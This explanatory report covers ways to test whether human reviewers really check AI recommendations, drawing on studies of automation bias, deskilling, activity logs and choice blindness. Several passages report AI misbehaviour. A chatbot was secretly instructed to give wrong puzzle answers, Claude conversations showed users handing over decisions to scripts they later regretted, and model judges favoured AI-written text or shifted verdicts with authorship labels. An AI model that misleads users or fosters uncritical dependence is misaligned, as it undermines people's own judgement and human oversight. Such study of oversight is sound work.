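The office can check whether planted errors are easier to catch than real ones by comparing how often officers catch each. In the original 1,000 claims, officers overrode 48 of the AI's 100 errors. If they caught 28 of 40 planted errors in the same period, the gap between 48% and 70% would be unlikely to arise by chance. The planted errors would probably be easier to spot or recognisable as plants, and the office should treat 70% as an overestimate of how often officers catch real errors. It needs to make this comparison early, because a 99% accurate AI will make too few real errors for it.

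### When a system fails by accident

Reviewers can't prepare for an unplanned test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

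A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs for a time, partly because database queries returned zeros in error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem sensible, because more than half of the investigations of under-scored cases led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations. When the score was too high, staff showed little sign of correcting for it except in the top band.

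Staff had not simply ignored the tool, since they investigated 71% of mandatory cases after its introduction, compared with 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory before it. But the results do not show that they noticed the wrong scores, because someone who weighed both the score and the phone call would produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

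The conditions were also favourable. Staff could consult the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even a correct score was only a prediction, so a wrong score did not always mean an investigation was unnecessary.

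A benefits office can learn from its own faults in the same way if it keeps the inputs behind each recommendation. After a fault, it can recalculate what the AI should have recommended. Then, among the claims where officers saw a recommendation to refuse, it can compare how often they overrode the mistaken recommendations with how often they overrode the sound ones.

### Testing people without the AI

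The Allegheny staff could draw on skills they had learned without the tool. An unaided test checks whether people still have such skills by having them do a sample of their normal work with the AI switched off. The result shows whether they could take over in an outage. It also gives some idea of how many AI errors they could catch, since an officer who can no longer assess a claim herself will struggle to see what is wrong with a recommendation.

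First judgements from a judge-first procedure are an imperfect substitute for unaided work, because the officer knows that the AI's answer is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on mammograms in which physicians became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

To measure change, the office needs a baseline from before it adopted the AI. It should then choose unaided claims at random and score them the same way each time. A comparison group that works without the AI throughout would also help, because claims may become harder even if officers' skills stay the same.

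Detecting a fall in unaided accuracy requires large samples. The office would need about 1,100 claims in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, and about 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%.

Testing unaided work on live claims would do harm without a safeguard. Officers who are right 80% of the time would get about 220 of the 1,100 claims wrong. The office should therefore either run the AI in the background and have a second person check every claim where it disagrees with the officer before a letter goes out, or test officers on closed claims.

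### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to detect these growths, and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

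The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

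The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI was introduced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which found no other direct evidence of clinical skill loss, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

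In one substantial change, Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster or seen patients with fewer adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect an unusually good first period.

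The results on AI days are consistent with some of these objections. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. A loss of unaided skill would not readily explain a drop when doctors were using the AI. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without it.

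The length of the study also makes it hard to say what the doctors lost. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A lapse in attention on days without AI seems more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse.

A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

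| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The measure also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not show whether doctors had begun to miss those.

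Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore disappear once people go back to working alone.

Other studies suggest that skills hold steady or improve, but they have similar weaknesses. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline after the AI was introduced. However, the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve through practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists.

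All of these studies concern one visual task, so they offer little guidance on whether a benefits officer would forget how to work out a claimant's income, but they do suggest when to test her. In an outage, officers would have to work without the AI at short notice after months of using it daily, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation than the Norwegians'. The office should therefore hold its unaided tests on scattered days while the AI is in regular use, without giving officers weeks to practise first.

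## Reading time, activity logs and self-reports

Planted errors and unaided tests cover only a small sample of claims, but the benefits office's software can log something about every claim, such as how long the officer had the file open, which documents she looked at and how much of the AI's draft letter she kept. These records take little effort to collect, but they are easy to over-interpret.

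### How long the officer took

Suppose a claim file runs to 900 words and an officer reads 240 words a minute. She would need 3.75 minutes (900 ÷ 240) to read it. If she approves the AI's recommendation 20 seconds after opening the file, she has had time to read about 80 words, so she didn't read the whole file. Even at double the speed, she would have needed almost two minutes.

Some decisions depend on only part of the file, so the office should set its floor at the shortest time someone could take to read the documents that matter. If those are a payslip and an income rule totalling 120 words, the floor is 30 seconds. Experienced officers can check the floor by timing themselves on a few claims of each type.

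An officer who has a file open for longer than the minimum reading time has not necessarily read it, because she may have been on the phone. A shorter time can also mislead if she read the file the day before, so the software should add up the time from every session before the decision.

Average reading time can hide decisions made too quickly for a full reading. An officer who spends 20 seconds on half her claims and 7 minutes 40 seconds on the rest averages four minutes, which is above the minimum time for a full reading. The office should instead report the share of decisions made in less than that minimum.

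Even an office without timers can check whether an officer had time to read her files. In a seven-hour day, she can read at most 112 files of 900 words. If she signs 400 decisions that day, she must have signed at least 288 of them without reading the full file.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a bill justifies the test or treatment. When it doesn't, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial. In March 2023, citing internal documents, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Someone reading 240 words a minute would read about five words in that time. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

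Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many of these cases they had handled, which allow an estimate of time per claim that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. According to the scorecards, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

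Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its own account, Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes, uses no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna said the remaining claims go to a doctor, no more than 50 at a time, for individual review.

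Patients have sued Cigna. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The judge dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let two proceed, but no court has yet decided what the doctors did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial is due on 30 November 2027.

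The dispute is partly about what a review should include. If a doctor only has to compare two codes with a policy, the review needs at least a few seconds. A doctor might even judge 50 identical mismatches together, in which case 1.2 seconds per claim would mean a minute for the batch. But former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw patients' records. One patient got a denial overturned after an outside doctor read his record and judged the test necessary. So an organisation has to decide what its reviewers must look at before it can say how long a review takes.

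### What the officer opened, and when

A log of opened documents is more specific than a timer. If the AI recommends refusing a claim because of the household's income, an officer who never opened the payslips can't have checked the income against them.

Researchers can use the log with planted errors to distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose each of the 40 planted errors is visible in only one document, and officers miss 12 of them. If they never opened the document in seven of those cases, they failed to look. In the other five, they looked but didn't notice the error, and training could help only in those five cases.

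The order of events also matters. An officer who opens the payslips before seeing the recommendation has had a chance to form her own view. If she reads the recommendation first and then opens only the documents it cites, she may just be confirming it. A search for something the AI didn't cite, such as a tax record or a hardship rule, is better evidence of checking, though the log still can't show whether she was trying to test the recommendation or support it.

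The office can learn more from comparing groups of claims than from any single log. Suppose officers open an average of five documents per claim in a random sample that they judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, but only two when the recommendation is already on the screen. Seeing the recommendation first probably makes them examine less, although some of the gap may arise because they know the office is recording their first judgement on the sampled claims.

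### When the AI's help is a draft or a conversation

If the AI drafts the letter, the office can calculate the share of words in the final letter that come straight from the draft. This is a poor measure on its own. An officer who finds that the AI mistook a monthly wage for a weekly one might turn a refusal into an award by changing 20 of 400 words, leaving 95% unchanged. A colleague might rewrite nearly every sentence in a friendlier tone but keep the wrong income.

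The office can also count how many of the draft's factual statements the officer checked. If the draft contains 12 and she opened the source for three, she checked at most 25%. Whether those three included the income figure that decided the case matters more than the percentage. Her messages to the AI are also a clue to whether she tested the recommendation, with questions such as "Which payslips did you use?", or only asked for edits such as "Make this shorter."

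Reading conversations one at a time soon becomes impractical, so researchers use AI models to classify them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, applied this method to 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, defined as a person coming away with false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these.

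A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "mild" meant the user asked for input but kept authority, "moderate" meant they regularly handed over significant decisions, and "severe" meant they handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Models then grouped and summarised the conversations so the researchers could study patterns while protecting users' privacy.

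More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations the researchers wanted to keep.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. When users handed over actions to the AI, it most often wrote a complete script. Users asked what to say, replied "perfect" and seldom objected.

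In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. An office that judged its AI by officers' satisfaction could therefore score it highest on the conversations in which officers thought least.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent messages the AI had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a decision have little reason to tell the chatbot, and people with a false belief usually don't know it is false. But a user who types "I'll send this" may never send it. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, whereas an office can compare the conversation with the claim file and the letter that went out.

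### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

Researchers can learn more from a conversation if they control whether the AI's answer is right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered seven puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

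Participants could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom worked without AI.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
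| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People with the AI were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65% without it), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers grew.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they infer surrender from the answer people give rather than how they reached it. Anyone who follows a wrong AI answer counts as having surrendered, which would include Officer D, who read every file and found the forgeries convincing.

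They also didn't record people's first judgements, and many people would have given the tempting wrong answer unaided. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, but people consulted the AI on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the advice affected only those cases, it lowered accuracy in them by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By this rough calculation, around 50 of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

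In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse both with and without the AI, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). By the signal-detection formula, their *d′* was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others, so they were better at judging the advice and not just more suspicious of it.

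Even these participants got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. A benefits office can rarely tell an officer immediately whether her decision was right, except in the debrief after a planted error.

Puzzles are a limited guide to casework. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used one type of task in a controlled setting, and that people in real jobs use AI repeatedly and learn from it. A puzzle also has no case file to check the AI's answer against, so people can only test the answer by solving the puzzle themselves.

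Some participants may have known the answers already. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, asked 473 people online about another common set of such puzzles. Depending on the puzzle, between 40% and 74% had seen it before. Adjusting for this hardly changed how scores on these puzzles related to scores on a newer set, so having seen the puzzles before may matter less than it seems.

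Shaw and Nave concede that such deference is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice when a system is statistically better than the person. Their own results partly support this. If right and wrong advice came up equally often, people with the AI averaged about 51% correct, five percentage points more than people without it, even though some of its advice was deliberately wrong. Participants in the first experiment also got no feedback that could have shown them this version of ChatGPT was unreliable.

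### What self-reports measure

Questionnaires are cheaper to run than experiments. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system" (a trust scale), how sure they are of an answer (a confidence scale), or how far a decision felt like their own (an agency scale). These ratings measure attitudes, which can differ from what people do. A claims officer may sincerely report low trust in the AI and still accept 98% of its recommendations because she has 40 claims to finish.

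People are also poor judges of their own thinking. Weatherhead and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Their answers had a correlation of only about 0.1 with their puzzle scores, so they explained about 1% of the differences in performance.

This limits what surveys about AI and thinking can show. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026). Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand their coursework and less critical thinking. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking.

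In both surveys, people described their own thinking. Someone who trusts the AI may think less, or may think just as hard but remember it as less effort. People who dislike hard thinking may also be quicker to trust the AI, so neither survey proves that trust makes people think less.

Feelings of agency have a similar weakness, because an officer can feel that a decision is entirely her own when she has only absorbed the AI's reasoning. A scale that measures these feelings can register a change, as in an experiment cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, where students who wrote with AI felt less ownership of their texts. But most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret.

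Self-reports are still useful when an office compares them with behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust score. Trust scores could therefore help an office decide which teams to test first. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so following the AI may have raised their scores.

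Confidence ratings are most useful when compared with accuracy. If officers say they are 90% sure of 200 decisions and 150 prove right, they are overconfident by 15 points. If they record their confidence before and after they see the AI's answer, the office can check whether the AI makes them more certain without making them more accurate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, but people were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

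### What traces can rule out

Reading times and activity logs can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one. Suppose officers decided 120 of 1,000 claims in less than the minimum reading time, and in another 40 never opened a document the decision depended on. The office can report that officers failed to examine at least 16% of the claims properly. It can't report that they reviewed the other 84%, because an officer can open every document, wait four minutes and approve the claim without reading anything.

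Even the 16% may be inaccurate, because officers may have read some files on paper or discussed them with a colleague, which the log would not show. The office should ask about a sample of the 160 before it relies on the figure. If the figure falls after officers learn about the floor, they may be reading more or just waiting longer before they click. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, since waiting longer would not raise the catch rate.

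## Whether people can justify their choices

An officer who approves a claim without reading the file will struggle to say which figure she based her decision on. Officers' reasons therefore provide evidence that activity logs can't, and the benefits office should collect them when officers accept the AI's recommendation as well as when they override it.

A reason that shows she examined the case has four parts:

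- Facts from this file, which someone else could look up.
- A link from those facts to the decision, usually a rule.
- The strongest consideration on the other side, and why it did not prevail.
- What would have changed the decision.

The office can turn these into a score from 0 to 3, in which each level includes the one below it.

| Score | What the reason contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No relevant fact specific to this claim, or a key fact that the file contradicts |
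| 1 | At least one correct fact from the file that bears on the decision |
| 2 | Also the rule or argument that leads from the fact to the decision |
| 3 | Also the strongest contrary consideration, and what would have changed the decision |

Suppose the AI recommends approving a claim and gives this explanation: "The household's income is below the limit and the claimant meets all other conditions." Two officers approve it and write:

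1. "Income is below the limit and the claimant meets all other conditions."
2. "Her March payslip shows 1,790 and the limit is 1,600. But 400 of that is a one-off bonus, which the rules leave out, so her countable income is 1,390. If she got the bonus every month, I would refuse."

The first reason scores 0 because it would fit almost any approval, and the officer could have copied it without opening the file. She may still have checked everything, but her reason gives no evidence of it. The second scores 3 because its writer names the payslip, applies the rule, deals with the figure that seemed to rule the claimant out, and says what would reverse the decision.

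Raters need the case file to check the reasons an officer gives, because an invented payslip figure can sound as convincing as a real one. If a claim is simple and no evidence points against the decision, an officer should not lose a mark for saying so. A high score doesn't mean the decision was right. For example, Officer D, who believed the forged payslips were real, could give excellent reasons for paying both claims.

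### How far two raters agree

Suppose two raters score the same 100 reasons, and a score of 2 or more counts as a pass. They agree on 80 reasons, passing 60 and failing 20. Each rater also passes 10 that the other fails, so each passes 70 in total.

Some of that agreement would occur even if they scored at random. Two raters who each pass 70% would both pass 49% of reasons by chance (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

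κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The percentage of agreement alone can be misleading. If each rater had passed 90 of the 100 reasons and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be about −0.11, which is slightly worse than random scoring would produce.

By a common convention, 0.52 counts as moderate agreement. That is good enough for comparing large groups of reasons, but not for judging one officer on a handful. If one team passes on 70 of 100 reasons and another on 55, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the office can be fairly confident that the first team gives better reasons. An individual officer's result could depend on who did the marking, since the two raters disagreed on ten of the 30 reasons that at least one of them failed.

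Averaging scores from more raters would improve reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average, the mean of two such raters has a reliability of about 0.69, and it takes four to exceed 0.8. Clarifying the instructions takes less work. The raters can discuss the 20 reasons they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric where it caused disagreement and score a fresh batch. With only 100 reasons, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, so a small improvement in the next batch would be weak evidence that the new rubric is better.

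Raters can also agree with each other but miss differences in how accurately people decide. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two AI designs that help people report illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell less with one design than with the other, but coders' ratings of explanation quality did not differ detectably between the designs. An office should therefore check whether officers who score higher for their reasons also catch more planted errors.

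### Scoring by language models

A language model could score every reason the office receives at little cost, but most of the evidence for doing this comes from other kinds of writing.

In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a human panel and a panel of language models both scored the creativity of teams' work. The advantage of teams that had AI early in their search for ideas was 0.79 standard deviations in the human scores and 0.70 in the models' scores. The difference has a standard error of 0.23, so it could be zero or as much as half a standard deviation. This gives some support for using models to compare groups, but it doesn't show that a model would score an individual text as a person would.

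Models may also favour writing like their own. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard that has not yet been peer-reviewed. They took 134 academics' reviews of scholarly papers, had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 pick the better one. It picked the AI's review every time. Three former journal editors, who ranked ten of the pairs, chose the AI's 87% of the time, so GPT-5.5's preference was probably not just bias. But a scorer that always favours AI-written text is a problem for the benefits office even if the text is better, because an officer who pasted in a reason from a chatbot would outscore a colleague who wrote her own.

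Telling a model whether a human or an AI wrote a text can also change its verdict. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared pairs of texts, sometimes with the labels "human" and "AI" swapped. Some praised a feature of a text under one label and criticised the same feature under the other. The office should therefore hide each reason's author, and any AI help, from the scorer. Human evaluators can mistake polish for quality, so *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) also suggests putting all submissions into a common format or having a model rewrite them in one style before scoring. If the office rewrote officers' reasons this way, someone would have to check that no facts had been added or removed.

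Before relying on a model, the office could have two people and the model score the same 200 reasons. If the model's kappa with each person is close to the 0.52 the two people reach with each other, the model could replace one of them in team comparisons. About 20 of the reasons should contain a deliberately altered payslip figure. If the model passes those reasons, it is scoring style without checking the file.

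### Reasons for choices people did not make

The main objection to scoring reasons is that people can explain a choice fluently even if the explanation had nothing to do with why they made it. The best evidence comes from *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005). In the experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected instead.

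Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other trials they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers compared these reasons with those for genuine choices and found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were. They call the effect choice blindness.

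Judgements of attractiveness are a matter of taste, and nothing depended on them in that experiment. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found a similar effect with moral and political opinions. Its survey covertly reversed two of the statements that each of the 160 participants had just rated. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

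Professionals can also justify a decision afterwards with evidence they misremember. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the cockpit's automation created opportunities for error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared.

An officer's sincere account is therefore weak evidence of what she was thinking. It is better evidence of whether the file supports her decision because, unlike a preference between two faces, a claim can be checked by anyone against the income limit and a payslip. An officer who approves a claim on instinct and then finds the payslip has still checked the income, and might have changed her mind if it had been too high. Finding reasons afterwards is a more serious problem for hardship exceptions, where an officer can find a plausible argument either way.

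### When the AI supplies the reason

The reason an officer gives may also come from the AI. If the screen shows an explanation, she can copy it, or absorb it and repeat it as her own.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how AI explanations affect reviewers. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners decide which of 48 real health equity proposals should go forward. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's pass or fail recommendation, or with the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

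| How often screeners' decisions matched the AI's | Alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Where the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Where the AI recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |

The recommendation alone had most of the effect. When the AI rejected a proposal on a subjective ground, such as whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw its written reasons. On factual grounds, such as whether the venture had a prototype, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

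More agreement would be welcome if it led to better decisions. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it, but that adding reasons did not improve quality further. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the newest version finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons made people less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, and led them to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

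The conditions encouraged screeners to defer to the AI. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per proposal, enough to read about 600 words at 240 words a minute, but GPT-4 wrote around 1,000 words, 200 on each of five criteria. Lane and colleagues also set the AI's threshold so that it would reject more than half of the proposals, and they call the exact level somewhat arbitrary. A more lenient threshold would have given screeners fewer rejections to follow.

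A more convincing explanation doesn't always change people's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned the output of two standard explanation techniques into stories. General users found the stories more convincing in 93% and 90% of cases, but they agreed with the AI no more often. In the benefits office, AI-written reasons probably influence an officer most when judging hardship, which the officer can't settle by looking up a figure.

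People also use AI to write reasons that are supposed to be their own. The editors of the journal *Organization Science* ran an AI detector over its peer reviews, in which experts in the field explain why the journal should publish or reject a paper. More than 30% of the reviews used some AI, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), though this is an estimate because detectors make mistakes. Those reviews were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains why this weakens written reasons as evidence. A written signal is informative if it takes knowledge and effort to produce, and generative AI lets anyone produce one with little of either.

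### Four checks on where a reason came from

In the judge-first sample, the software can lock the officer's first judgement and a sentence explaining it before the AI's explanation appears. This stops her from borrowing from that explanation, although she could still paste the file into another chatbot.

At the end of the day, a supervisor can pick a few claims at random and ask the officer to explain aloud, without notes, what settled each one. If her written reasons average 2.5 on the rubric and her spoken ones average 1, another person or an AI tool may have written the written ones. But someone who decides 40 claims a day will forget some of them, and some people explain themselves badly under questioning. The office should therefore compare her gap with those of colleagues questioned after the same delay.

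A supervisor can check an officer's reasoning by changing one fact in a case and asking for the new decision. For the approved claim, the supervisor might ask what would happen if the bonus were part of the claimant's regular pay. The claimant's countable income would then be 1,790, so the officer should refuse. Half of the changes, such as a different employer, should leave the decision the same, or officers will learn to reverse every answer. An officer who guesses has a one in 16 chance of getting four such questions right. This check avoids part of the choice-blindness problem because it tests whether the officer can apply her reason to a new case without relying on her memory of the old one, though she might still be working out that reason for the first time.

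The software can measure how closely an officer's reason follows the AI's wording by counting how many of its three-word sequences also appear in the AI's explanation. All ten sequences in the first sample reason match. The count misses paraphrases, such as "She earns less than the threshold and satisfies the remaining criteria", which has no matches but still scores 0 on the rubric. Sequences can also match because the officer and the AI quote the same rule, so the office needs a baseline from reasons that officers wrote before the explanation appeared.

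The last check can cover every claim, but the others can cover only a sample. None of the checks requires an officer to write more than a sentence.

### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

Asking people to justify their choices might be worthwhile even if their reasons didn't measure the quality of their decisions, if people think harder when they expect to give reasons. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants could miss an event because the aid did not announce it, or follow the aid's advice even though other instruments contradicted it. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than those who were not.

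The effect was less clear among professionals. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't show that an organisation can make people feel accountable by requiring them to give reasons.

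Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more self-critically. Accountability works best if people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and they defend what they did if they learn only after committing themselves that they must explain it. Accountability can also make judgement worse, because people who feel they must consider everything give weight to irrelevant details.

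A benefits manager who is known to favour the AI is a poor choice to read officers' reasons for their decisions. The office would do better to tell officers in advance that someone from another team will read a random sample of their reasons and assess how they reached their decisions.

Judging people only by results may discourage them from looking at the reasons for an AI's predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-White borrowers. The avoidance faded when the explanations covered only financial matters.

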